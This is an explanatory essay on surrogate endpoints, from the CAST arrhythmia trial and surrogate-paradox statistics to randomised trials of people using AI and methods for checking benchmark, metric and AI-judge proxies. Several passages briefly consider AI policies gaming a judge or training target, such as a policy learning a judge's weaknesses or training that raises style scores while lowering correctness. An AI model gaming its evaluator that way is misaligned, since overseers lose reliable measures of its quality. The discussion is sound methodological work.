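After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many premature beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It enrolled patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and whose heart attack had happened between six days and two years earlier. The researchers first checked whether a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, and randomised only patients in whom it did. So they knew before the comparison began that the treatment moved the proxy, premature beats.

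The investigators assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to matching placebos. They stopped both drugs after an average of ten months because too many of the treated patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
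| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio for deaths from arrhythmia was 2.6. A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, gives these ratios as 2.5 and 3.6, which may come from the trial's 1989 preliminary report.

The causal graph needs at least four variables: the drug, the premature beats, death, and the damage from the heart attack. A badly damaged heart produces more premature beats and is more likely to fail, so the beats predict death even if they don't cause it. If damage were the only cause of death in the graph, suppressing the beats would have left mortality unchanged. Because mortality rose, the graph also needs a harmful path from the drug to death. Suppressing the beats may itself have been harmful, or the drug may have harmed the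 heart in some other way. The investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown.

Tracking a few more proxies would not have helped much, because fainting, heart failure, new nonfatal heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in the two groups.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial result from a narrow group of heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) repeat a claim in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* that flecainide killed over 50,000 people. This claim calls for the same caution, because nobody counted those deaths in a trial and the figure must rest on extrapolation to patients outside it.

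### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for a surrogate. Let A be the treatment (1 if a person receives it, 0 if not), P the proxy and T the target. Prentice's criterion is that, once we know the proxy, the treatment tells us nothing more about the target:

Pr(T | P, A = 1) = Pr(T | P, A = 0)

Researchers can check this by regressing the target on the treatment, then adding the proxy to the regression and seeing whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero. Prentice also wanted the proxy to be strongly related to the target.

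When the criterion holds, the two groups can differ in their average target only because they differ in their proxy values. If people with better proxy values also do better on the target, a treatment that shifts everyone toward better proxy values must improve the average target. So if premature beats predicted death among the trial's patients, the arrhythmia drugs cannot have met the criterion.

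But researchers can run this check only after they have measured the target in both groups, and by then they can simply compare the averages. The criterion adds nothing useful to that comparison, because it doesn't justify conclusions about individual people, about what the proxy causes, or about the next treatment.

Ma and colleagues show the problem for individuals with an invented treatment, where both the proxy and the outcome are either good or poor.

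| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a good proxy | 40% | 80% |
| Good outcomes among people with a good proxy | 75% | 75% |
| Good outcomes among people with a poor proxy | 50% | 50% |
| Good outcomes overall | 60% | 70% |

The middle rows match, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. The treatment worsens nobody's proxy, and within either group a better proxy never worsens anybody's outcome. Yet 23.5% of people would have had a good outcome without the treatment and have a poor one because of it. Another 33.5% gain, which leaves an average improvement of 10 percentage points. (The paper prints an average effect of 0.03, but its own probabilities give 0.10.)

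A trial of any size could not reveal the 23.5%, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, and researchers see only one of the two outcomes. Ma and colleagues derive formulas for the range that the data allow, and in this example they put the share of people harmed between zero and 30%. A hospital that cares only about the average could reasonably use the treatment, but a developer whose new model helps a third of its users and harms almost a quarter may want to know which users it harms.

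The criterion can also hold when the treatment harms everyone. With a common cause C and some independent noise, Ma and colleagues give these equations, here without their constants:

P = A + C + noise

T = P − 2A − 4C + noise

The treatment raises the proxy by 1, which raises the target by 1, but it also lowers the target directly by 2, so each treated person ends up 1 point worse off. Among people with the same proxy value, C is half a point lower on average in the treated than in the untreated, because the treatment supplied part of the treated people's proxy value. Since C lowers the target by 4 per point, this difference adds 2 points to the treated people's target. That exactly offsets the direct harm, so the comparison doesn't show it.

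This happens because people with the same proxy value in the two groups differ in other ways. Randomising the treatment doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't randomise the proxy. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that holding the surrogate fixed in a regression is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

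The example is limited as a warning, though, because a team that checked for a positive correlation as well as Prentice's criterion would have rejected the proxy. Within each group, the expected target falls by 1 for each one-point increase in the proxy, so the two are negatively correlated.

### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the proxy and a negative effect on the target, even though the proxy has a positive effect on the target. Many later papers, including *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013), require only a positive correlation between proxy and target, rather than a causal effect. This looser definition suits AI better because a judge's score or a benchmark result rarely causes the outcome that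 developers care about. The equations of Ma and colleagues are a paradox only in the stricter sense.

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways in which the paradox can arise.

A treatment may affect the target directly, by a path that doesn't go through the proxy. For example, if it raises the proxy by 1 point, which adds 0.5 to the target, but its direct effect is −0.8, the target falls by 0.3. Ma and colleagues mention warfarin, which prevents strokes but can also cause fatal bleeding. In the earlier example, training that made an assistant's answers more stylish and less correct also harmed the target directly.

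The proxy and the target may also share a common cause, as they did in the earlier graph. There they correlated at 0.8, even though raising the proxy by one point lowered the target by 0.2.

A treatment can also raise the average proxy but lower the average target if patients differ both in how the treatment changes their proxy and in how much the proxy affects their target. Suppose the treatment raises the proxy by 2 points in 60% of patients, for whom each point adds only 0.1 to the target. In the other 40%, each point adds 1 to the target, but the treatment lowers the proxy by 1. The treatment then raises the proxy by 0.8 on average, and a point of the proxy adds 0.46 to the target on average, yet the average target falls by 0.28. This happens even if the treatment has no direct effect on the target and the proxy and target have no common cause. If the treatment had left the second group's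 proxy unchanged, the average target would have risen by 0.12, so the reversal requires the treatment to lower the proxy in some patients.

This last route is an unlikely explanation for the arrhythmia deaths, because the researchers randomised only patients whose premature beats the drug had suppressed. It is more plausible for an AI assistant, because new training could raise the judge's scores on thousands of easy questions that users could have answered themselves, and slightly lower them on the few where a wrong answer does harm.

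*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists VanderWeele's questions about a proposed surrogate, one for each of the three routes. Might the treatment harm the outcome by another path? Might confounding explain the correlation? Might the treatment move the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? If the answer to each is "probably not", one can have more confidence in the surrogate, though the review notes that this assessment is subjective. For a reward model, the answer to the first two will often be "quite possibly".

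### Conditions that exclude it

VanderWeele also gave conditions that are sufficient to exclude the paradox. Let C stand for all the common causes of proxy and target. Among people with the same C:

- the average target never falls when the treatment goes from 0 to 1 with the proxy held fixed, or when the proxy rises with the treatment held fixed;
- the treatment never lowers the chance that the proxy exceeds any given value.

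Within each level of C, the treatment then shifts the proxy upward, a higher proxy doesn't lower the target, and the treatment does no harm by another path. The average target can't fall at any level of C, so it can't fall overall. But C usually includes things nobody has measured, so people have to argue for these conditions and can't simply test them.

Wu and colleagues proposed a condition in 2011 that uses only observed quantities. The average target must rise with the proxy in at least one of the two groups, and at every value of the proxy, the average target must be at least as high in the treated group as in the untreated group. If the condition holds and the treatment shifts the proxy upward, the treatment can't lower the average target. As with Prentice's criterion, researchers must measure the target in both groups to check the condition. It doesn't rule out harm to individuals,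 since the treatment that harmed 23.5% of people satisfies it.

Showing that the treatment affects the target only through the proxy, a property statisticians call strong surrogacy, isn't enough, because the treatment that improved the proxy in the wrong people also had this property. Ma and colleagues prove that when a strong surrogate has only two values, the share of people harmed on the target can't exceed the share harmed on the proxy plus the share for whom a better proxy worsens the target. This guarantee doesn't hold when the surrogate has three values.

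Most of these criteria come from settings where the proxy happens before the target and might cause it, as a shrinking tumour might prolong life. AI proxies seldom fit this pattern, since a model's benchmark score and the advice it gives a patient are usually both effects of its abilities. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes this case among its causal diagrams, with one arrow from the treatment to the surrogate, another from the treatment to survival, and no arrow between the surrogate and survival. The surrogate then isn't a mediator, but it could still predict the outcome if treatments with large effects on one tend to have large effects on the other, which takes more than one treatment to establish.

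### Principal stratification and its critics

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different criterion to avoid comparing different kinds of people. Each person has two potential proxy values, one with the treatment and one without it. In Ma and colleagues' first hypothetical trial, 20% of people have a poor proxy either way, 40% have a good one either way, and 40% have a good one only with treatment. These groups are principal strata. A person's stratum doesn't depend on whether they receive the treatment, so comparing treated and untreated people within a stratum gives a causal effect.

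Prentice's comparison mixes the strata. Half of the treated people with a good proxy are from the stratum that would have had one anyway, and half are from the stratum that has one because of the treatment. The untreated people with a good proxy are all from the stratum that would have one either way.

*Informed decision‐making* explains that Frangakis and Rubin set two requirements for a valid surrogate. One is causal necessity, which means that the treatment can affect the target only if it affects the proxy. In Ma and colleagues' version, people whose proxy would be the same with or without the treatment must also have the same distribution of outcomes either way. This rules out a direct effect that shows up in the averages for those strata. But benefits and harms can cancel within a stratum, and in another of their examples the treatment again harms 23.5% of people even though the proxy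 meets the requirement. Researchers also can't observe a person's stratum, because they see only one of the two proxy values, so they need further assumptions to estimate anything.

According to Ma and colleagues, Pearl and Bareinboim raised a more basic objection by showing that a surrogate can meet the criterion and still be a poor predictor of the treatment's effect on the outcome. For example, a drug might lower both fever and infection in exactly the same patients, by separate paths. Wherever the fever doesn't change, neither does the infection, so fever meets the criterion. But an ice bath also lowers the fever, and it leaves the infection unchanged. The criterion describes what one treatment did in one trial, while people want a surrogate to predict what a different treatment will do. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asked whether the framework was a goal or merely a tool.

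*Commentary on "Principal Stratification"*, a reply from vaccine researchers, concedes much of this. It says that a leading measure of this type is not of ultimate scientific interest because it evaluates a surrogate only within the setting of a particular trial. It defends the measure as useful for choosing which immune responses to study in early trials, and for later judging whether a surrogate carries over to new settings. Those uses seem reasonable, but the prediction problem still requires other methods.

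### Evidence from several trials

The main alternative is to compare treatment effects across many trials. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual-level surrogates, which are associated with the target across participants, from trial-level surrogates. With a trial-level surrogate, a treatment's average effect on the proxy predicts its average effect on the target. Each trial contributes one point to the comparison, however many people took part.

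A single trial can't show how a treatment's effect on the proxy relates to its effect on the target, because a line of any slope can be drawn through one point. Even with several trials, the uncertainty about the next one can be large. Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting a prediction interval, the likely range for a new trial, instead of only a confidence interval for the average. In their formula, the half-width of a 95% prediction interval includes a multiplier that falls from 4.3 with three trials to 2.2 with thirteen.

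Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on measures by Elliott and others that turn such data into a risk of the paradox. They assume that the effects on proxy and target follow a joint normal distribution across trials. An AI developer could use the same calculation for model upgrades. In an invented record of past upgrades, the benchmark gain averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, the gain in users' success rate averages 1 point with a standard deviation of 2, and the two correlate at 0.8. For an upgrade that gains g points on the benchmark, the expected gain for users is

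1 + 0.533 × (g − 5)

with a standard deviation of 1.2 around it. An upgrade that gains 5 points on the benchmark has about a 20% chance of making users less successful. One that gains only 2 points has a 69% chance, even though its benchmark score went up. To bring the risk down to 5%, the upgrade would have to gain about 6.8 points.

So a strong correlation between effects doesn't exclude the paradox, particularly if the typical benefit to users is small. The risk can also differ between groups of people, so Shafie Khorassani and colleagues let it depend on patients' characteristics. The calculation also assumes that the next upgrade comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which stops being true when a team starts training directly on the benchmark.

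### Trials of people using AI

One of several randomised trials on the effects of using AI comes close to a surrogate paradox. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey either no AI, a standard chat interface to GPT-4, or a version instructed to give hints and protect learning. Compared with the group without AI, students using the standard interface scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it.

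Practice marks are normally a reasonable proxy for learning, because students who understand more solve more problems. GPT-4 added a second path to higher marks by supplying answers, and probably also reduced the work that produces learning. With the tutoring version, practice marks rose by 127% and most of the harm to exam results disappeared. The version with the larger rise in practice marks therefore also had the better exam results, but neither rise was much evidence of what students had learned.

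In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the UK public descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024, or whatever source they would normally use at home.

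| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations suggest why the models' advantage was lost. Participants often left out important details, and a relevant condition came up in only about two thirds of the conversations. Even when it did, participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Neither problem affects the score when researchers type in the complete description and grade the reply.

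The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), concerns a score that matters for safety because models that can answer hard questions about laboratory work might help untrained people do dangerous work. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

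Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models and the internet and the rest with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A rough confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

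The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it does little to show that the effect was zero. Few people in either group finished, so the main measure was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. The trial also didn't cover people with some training or the stronger models released since.

In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had by then solved about 62% of the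 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs automatic tests on fixes to real software.

So the developers' own impressions were a bad proxy for time saved. In August 2025, METR also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from these projects by itself. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but a reviewer judged that none of it was ready to merge, because of gaps in areas such as documentation, test coverage and code quality. Automatic tests don't score most of these gaps, and a developer has to spend time fixing them.

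In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered both estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time AI saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Randomisation allows a fair comparison among the tasks developers submit, but it doesn't correct for this earlier selection.

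Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied a longer chain of outcomes, though nobody randomised who used AI. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Someone who used coding activity as a proxy for useful software would have overestimated the benefit several times over. However, downloads also depend on how much software people want, so a flat total doesn't prove that the extra releases were worthless.

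### Why these trials don't validate or refute a benchmark

The trials by Bean and METR mainly compare people with AI to people without it. People without AI have no benchmark score, so this comparison can't show that medical exams and SWE-bench are bad surrogates. To learn whether a benchmark predicts human outcomes, researchers have to compare people who use models with different scores.

The two comparisons can conflict in either direction. In the table, three invented models score 40, 70 and 90 on a benchmark, and people without AI succeed at a task half the time.

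| | Model scoring 40 | Model scoring 70 | Model scoring 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' success, case 1 | 35% | 42% | 48% |
| Users' success, case 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In case 1, every trial comparing AI with no AI finds that AI does harm, yet the benchmark ranks the models perfectly and its scores suggest that a slightly better model would be worth having. In case 2, every such trial finds a benefit, but the benchmark can't help anyone choose between the models. The existing trials do refute a cruder inference, that people using a model will perform about as well as the model does alone.

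Bean and colleagues randomised people across three models, and users did about equally badly with each. But we can't learn much about a benchmark from only three models, and these three, when tested alone, scored so close to the maximum at identifying medical conditions that their scores could hardly differ.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar et al., 2024) made this comparison for programming. In the study, 243 programmers solved tasks either without a model or with one of seven models whose benchmark scores varied widely, provided through automatic code completion or a chat window. Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but not in proportion, so a large gap in scores could correspond to a small gap in productivity. Which model's suggestions programmers preferred did not correlate with how well they actually performed. In this setting, the automatic benchmark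 was a usable surrogate for the direction of an improvement, but human approval, which much training relies on, was not.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, randomly assigning them to work either unaided or with one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of computation. For every tenfold increase in training computation, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so a benchmark that predicts the benefit for one group could be badly wrong for another.

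*Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025), a second experiment by Merali, again used 13 models, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers taking part. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%. The gains were smaller on tasks where the model had to use tools over several steps than on plain analysis.

These experiments support the view that more capable models help people more. They are weaker evidence for any particular benchmark, because Merali's explanatory variable was training computation, and nearly every capability score rises with it. Randomising people across models also doesn't randomise the models' scores. A model with a higher score usually also has more computation, newer data and a better interface, any of which could explain why the translators did better. The results are therefore much more useful for choosing which existing model to buy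 than for deciding whether to train the next one to score higher.

To test the latter, a developer would have to start from one model, train some copies toward the benchmark and others differently, and randomly assign people to the copies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did something similar for persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 19 models and almost 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasiveness raised it by as much as 51%, more than they expected from making models larger, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Comparing larger and smaller models alone would not have shown how much specific training could change persuasiveness.

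The main obstacle is the cost of running trials with enough people. If about half of users succeed, a trial needs roughly 1,600 people per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two versions. Thirteen versions would need about 20,000 people, although fitting one trend across all of them would take fewer. Companies that already run experiments on millions of users can run trials this large if their own records include the outcome they care about.

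## Deployed systems: checking a proxy against past experiments and small samples of the target

Some outcomes take a year to observe, so even a company with millions of users may have to make a decision before it can measure the outcome it cares about. Suppose a software firm wants to know whether a new support assistant makes customers more likely to renew. It can't wait for renewals before every launch, but it can measure early signs of satisfaction, and it has old records that link those signs to renewal.

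### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early proxies into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two datasets. The experiment records who received the treatment and what happened to the proxies P, but not the target T. The older records contain P and T, but not the treatment. Both can include facts X from before the treatment, such as the size of the customer's business. The index is a prediction from the older records:

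index(p, x) = average T among customers with P = p and X = x

The analyst calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. If the firm assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect on the target is

average index with the treatment − average index without it

When the relationships are linear, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each proxy by that proxy's regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose a regression on the older records shows that renewal is 30 percentage points more likely if the assistant resolved the customer's first question, and 2 points more likely for each extra point in the customer's rating. In the experiment, the new assistant raises the share of first questions resolved by 5 percentage points and the average rating by 0.2. The predicted effect on renewal is 0.30 × 5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9 percentage points.

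This requires two assumptions besides a fair experiment. The first is Prentice's criterion, that once we know the proxies and X, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the target. In a causal graph, this holds if every path from the treatment to the target goes through the proxies and no unmeasured variable affects both the proxies and the target. The second, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that the proxies predict the target in the same way in both datasets.

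Suppose the new assistant also asks for personal data, which puts some customers off and lowers renewal by 3 points without changing either proxy. The true effect is then −1.1 points, but the estimate is still 1.9. Or suppose comparability fails because competitors now resolve questions quickly too, so a resolved question adds only 10 points to the chance of renewal. The true effect is then 0.9 points, less than half the estimate. Athey and colleagues prove that when either assumption fails, the method still correctly estimates the treatment's effect on the index, though the index no longer stands in for the target.

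The two datasets can't reveal such a failure, because neither contains both the treatment and the target. Athey and colleagues show that the assumptions have no testable implications in these data. They recommend using several proxies to make the first assumption more plausible. In one example, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second proxy would probably reduce the error. It would help less if someone then optimised both proxies, since a website can also keep visitors longer without making them more interested in the product.

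They tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside and used three other locations as the older records, ignoring who had received training there. Using outcomes from only the first six quarters, they produced estimates close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in employment that the proxies don't predict. But the standard error measures only chance error, so it can be small even when the index is biased.

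Athey and colleagues see this result as one entry in a future library of indices that have matched long-term effects. Such a library would help predict the effects of similar job programmes, but it would be much less useful for predicting the effects of an AI system trained to raise the proxies, because such a system resembles the clickbait advertisement more than the informative ones.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

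Companies that have run hundreds of experiments can check a proxy the way medical researchers check a trial-level surrogate. They correlate each experiment's effect on the proxy with its effect on the long-term metric, often called the north star. Correlating the levels of the two metrics across users would not show whether changes that raise the proxy also raise the long-term metric, because enthusiastic users may both click more and stay longer even if changes that increase clicks drive people away.

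Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics in this way across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They also measured each metric's sensitivity, the share of experiments in which it moved by a statistically significant amount. More sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the long-term north star. The north star's short-term value had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. They found weighted combinations of metrics that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction as it.

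Zito and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their correlations. An experiment only estimates each effect, and the estimates for the proxy and the north star usually come from the same customers. If chance puts more enthusiastic customers in the treatment group, both estimates will be too high.

Suppose the true effects on the proxy and the target have a variance of 1 each and are uncorrelated, so the proxy is useless. The estimation errors also have a variance of 1 each, and they correlate at 0.8. The covariances add up, and so do the variances:

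covariance of the estimated effects = 0 + 0.8 = 0.8

variance of each estimated effect = 1 + 1 = 2

correlation of the estimated effects = 0.8 / 2 = 0.4

Running more experiments of the same size would only measure the misleading correlation of 0.4 more precisely. Running each experiment on ten times as many customers would cut the error variance to 0.1 and the correlation to about 0.07. The shared error can also hide a harmful proxy. If the true effects correlated at −0.3, the estimated effects from experiments of the original size would still correlate at +0.25.

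### Removing the shared error

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, correct for this with a hierarchical model that separates true effects from errors. They assume that each experiment's true effects come from a common distribution and that the estimates scatter around those true effects. They estimate the size and correlation of the errors from differences between customers within an experiment, then attribute the rest of the observed covariance to the true effects. In the example, subtracting the error covariance of 0.8 from the observed covariance of 0.8 leaves a true-effect covariance of zero.

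They then judge a proxy by how well its estimated effect tracks the true effect on the target:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + error variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8, but its errors have three times the variance of its true effects. Proxy B has a true correlation of 0.5, and its errors have a fifth of the variance of its true effects. A's quality is 0.40 and B's is 0.46, so B is the better choice. With ten times as many customers, A's quality rises to 0.70 and B's to 0.50, so A is better. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the next experiment, and their method adjusts the weights in a combined proxy to that size.

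Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 experiments on an industrial recommendation system, where the errors of many proxies correlated at about 0.6 with those of the north star. They combined three proxies and tested the combination on experiments they had not used to choose the weights. One of their measures was how often a proxy and the north star both moved significantly in the same direction, minus how often they moved in opposite directions, rescaled. Their combination scored 0.67, while an earlier method and the best single proxy each scored 0.61. Their combination also moved significantly in 18% of experiments, compared with only 6% for the best single proxy.

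These gains are modest, and the test compares the proxy with noisy estimates of the north star, so errors shared by the two can still affect the result. The new combination's quality was 0.30. If the effects are jointly normal with mean zero, the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Decisions based only on large, significant effects should get the sign right more often.

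### When the correction worsens the choice

A company choosing a proxy needs to rank the candidates correctly, which does not always require an accurate estimate for each one. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that removing the shared error can worsen the ranking. In his example, the true effects on proxy A have a covariance of 1.0 with those on the north star metric, and the shared error adds another 1.0. For proxy B, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. A therefore leads by 2.0 to 1.2 before the correction, but by only 1.0 to 0.8 after it.

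The correction is exact, but it shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty due to the limited number of experiments. The company would therefore need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

This argument depends on whether better proxies also tend to share more error with the north star. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, checked this with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. He split each experiment's customers into two random halves and compared the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the north star in the other. The errors were independent because they came from different people. Across candidates, agreement measured this way had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the amount of shared error.

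Provenzano then built a simulation from the company's data and gave every correction the exact error covariances. Without any correction, the simulated ranking ordered 82% of pairs of proxies correctly. Correcting only for the noise in the proxy's own estimates raised accuracy to 85%, while one method that removed the shared error entirely lowered it to 64%. When he set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected ranking's accuracy fell to 60%, so the shared error had contained useful information.

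The evidence comes from one company, whose north star metric is unusually noisy. Only about 10% of the variation in the metric's estimated effects reflected true differences between experiments. Most of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14, the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. In tests on held-out experiments, the methods ranked in nearly the order the simulation predicted, but no individual correction differed from the uncorrected ranking by a statistically significant amount.

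The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tripuraneni and colleagues want to know how closely a proxy follows the target, while Provenzano wants to pick the best proxy from a list. A company needs to do both, because the best proxy on a list may still be useless. It could make a shortlist from the uncorrected ranking, then use separate halves of the customers to check whether the top proxy is good enough.

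Keeping the shared error is riskier when a product change, such as adding clickbait, raises one quantity but lowers another that is positively correlated with it across customers. Provenzano notes that earlier researchers expected this pattern. It also seems likely when developers train an AI system on one of the two quantities.

### Calibrating an AI judge

When the proxy is an AI judge's score, a team can usually obtain some labels for the target within days, so it doesn't have to rely only on past experiments. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) adapts the surrogate index to this case. In its causal graph, the policy and the prompt determine the answer, and the answer affects both the judge's score and the oracle label. There is no arrow from the score to the label, so the score is not a mediator. The relation between the score and the label can change when a new policy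 writes a different kind of answer, even if the prompts stay the same.

First, the judge scores every answer from one base policy, and the oracle labels a small random share of them. The team then fits a calibration curve that converts each score into an expected label. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. A version that also accounts for answer length can correct for a judge that favours long answers.

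Next, the team has the other policies answer the same prompts, scores their answers with the judge, converts the scores and averages them. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly resamples the data and refits the curve, because a curve based on a few hundred labels is itself uncertain.

The last step is an audit of each new policy. The oracle labels perhaps 50 to 200 of its answers, and the team calculates the residual for each one:

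residual = oracle label − label predicted from the score

If the average residual clearly differs from zero, the calibration does not carry over to that policy. The team then has to recalibrate with labels from the new policy or decline to report its average quality. This check requires no causal assumption, because a policy's average label equals its average prediction plus its average residual.

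This test would have revealed the problem in the earlier example where training added style and reduced correctness, even though the correlation within each version stayed at 0.8. The average residual there is −1.46, and with 50 labels its standard error would be below 0.1.

### Five policies and an artificial oracle

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The five policies were a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge.

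The calibrated method that included length ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly, averaged over different sample sizes and shares of labelled answers. With all the prompts and labels for 5% of the answers, it ranked 99% correctly. Raw scores already ranked 91% correctly on average, so calibration improved the ranking only a little. It helped much more with estimating how good a policy was. Confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true average, while the calibrated ones contained it about 95% of the time, for the four policies other than the unhelpful one.

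Three of the four new policies passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the calibrated judge greatly overrated its answers. The error didn't change the policy's rank, but it made the estimate of its quality badly wrong.

The oracle in this experiment was GPT-5, another language model, so the results show that a cheap model can stand in for a more expensive one, but not that either agrees with people. If both models overrate confident answers equally, the average residual is zero and the audit misses the error. Landesberg and Narayan say that in practice the oracle would usually be human raters or a business outcome, but their method doesn't cover how to choose one. They also distribute the method as their own software library, so an independent test with human labels would be valuable.

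A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using unit tests to decide whether code was correct. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the average residual was −0.065, so its scores were still too high after calibration.

None of the policies had been trained against the judge. Deliberate unhelpfulness is easy for an audit to detect, but a policy that has learned the judge's particular weaknesses might be harder to detect. Its outputs might also score higher than any in the labelled sample, where the calibration curve is flat because it has no data.

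With GPT-5 as the oracle, labelling 5% of the answers and judging the rest cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything. The $4 doesn't include audits. Calibration used about 250 labels, and auditing four policies with 100 labels each would take another 400, so audits could easily be the largest expense if the oracle is a paid specialist.

### Why a calibration fails

A non-zero residual doesn't show which part of the causal graph has changed. It can appear even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the base policy is right half the time. Then 82% of passing answers and 11% of failing answers are correct. If a new policy is right 80% of the time, 76% of its answers pass. The old calibration predicts that 0.76 × 82% + 0.24 × 11%, or about 65%, are correct, which is 15 points too low.

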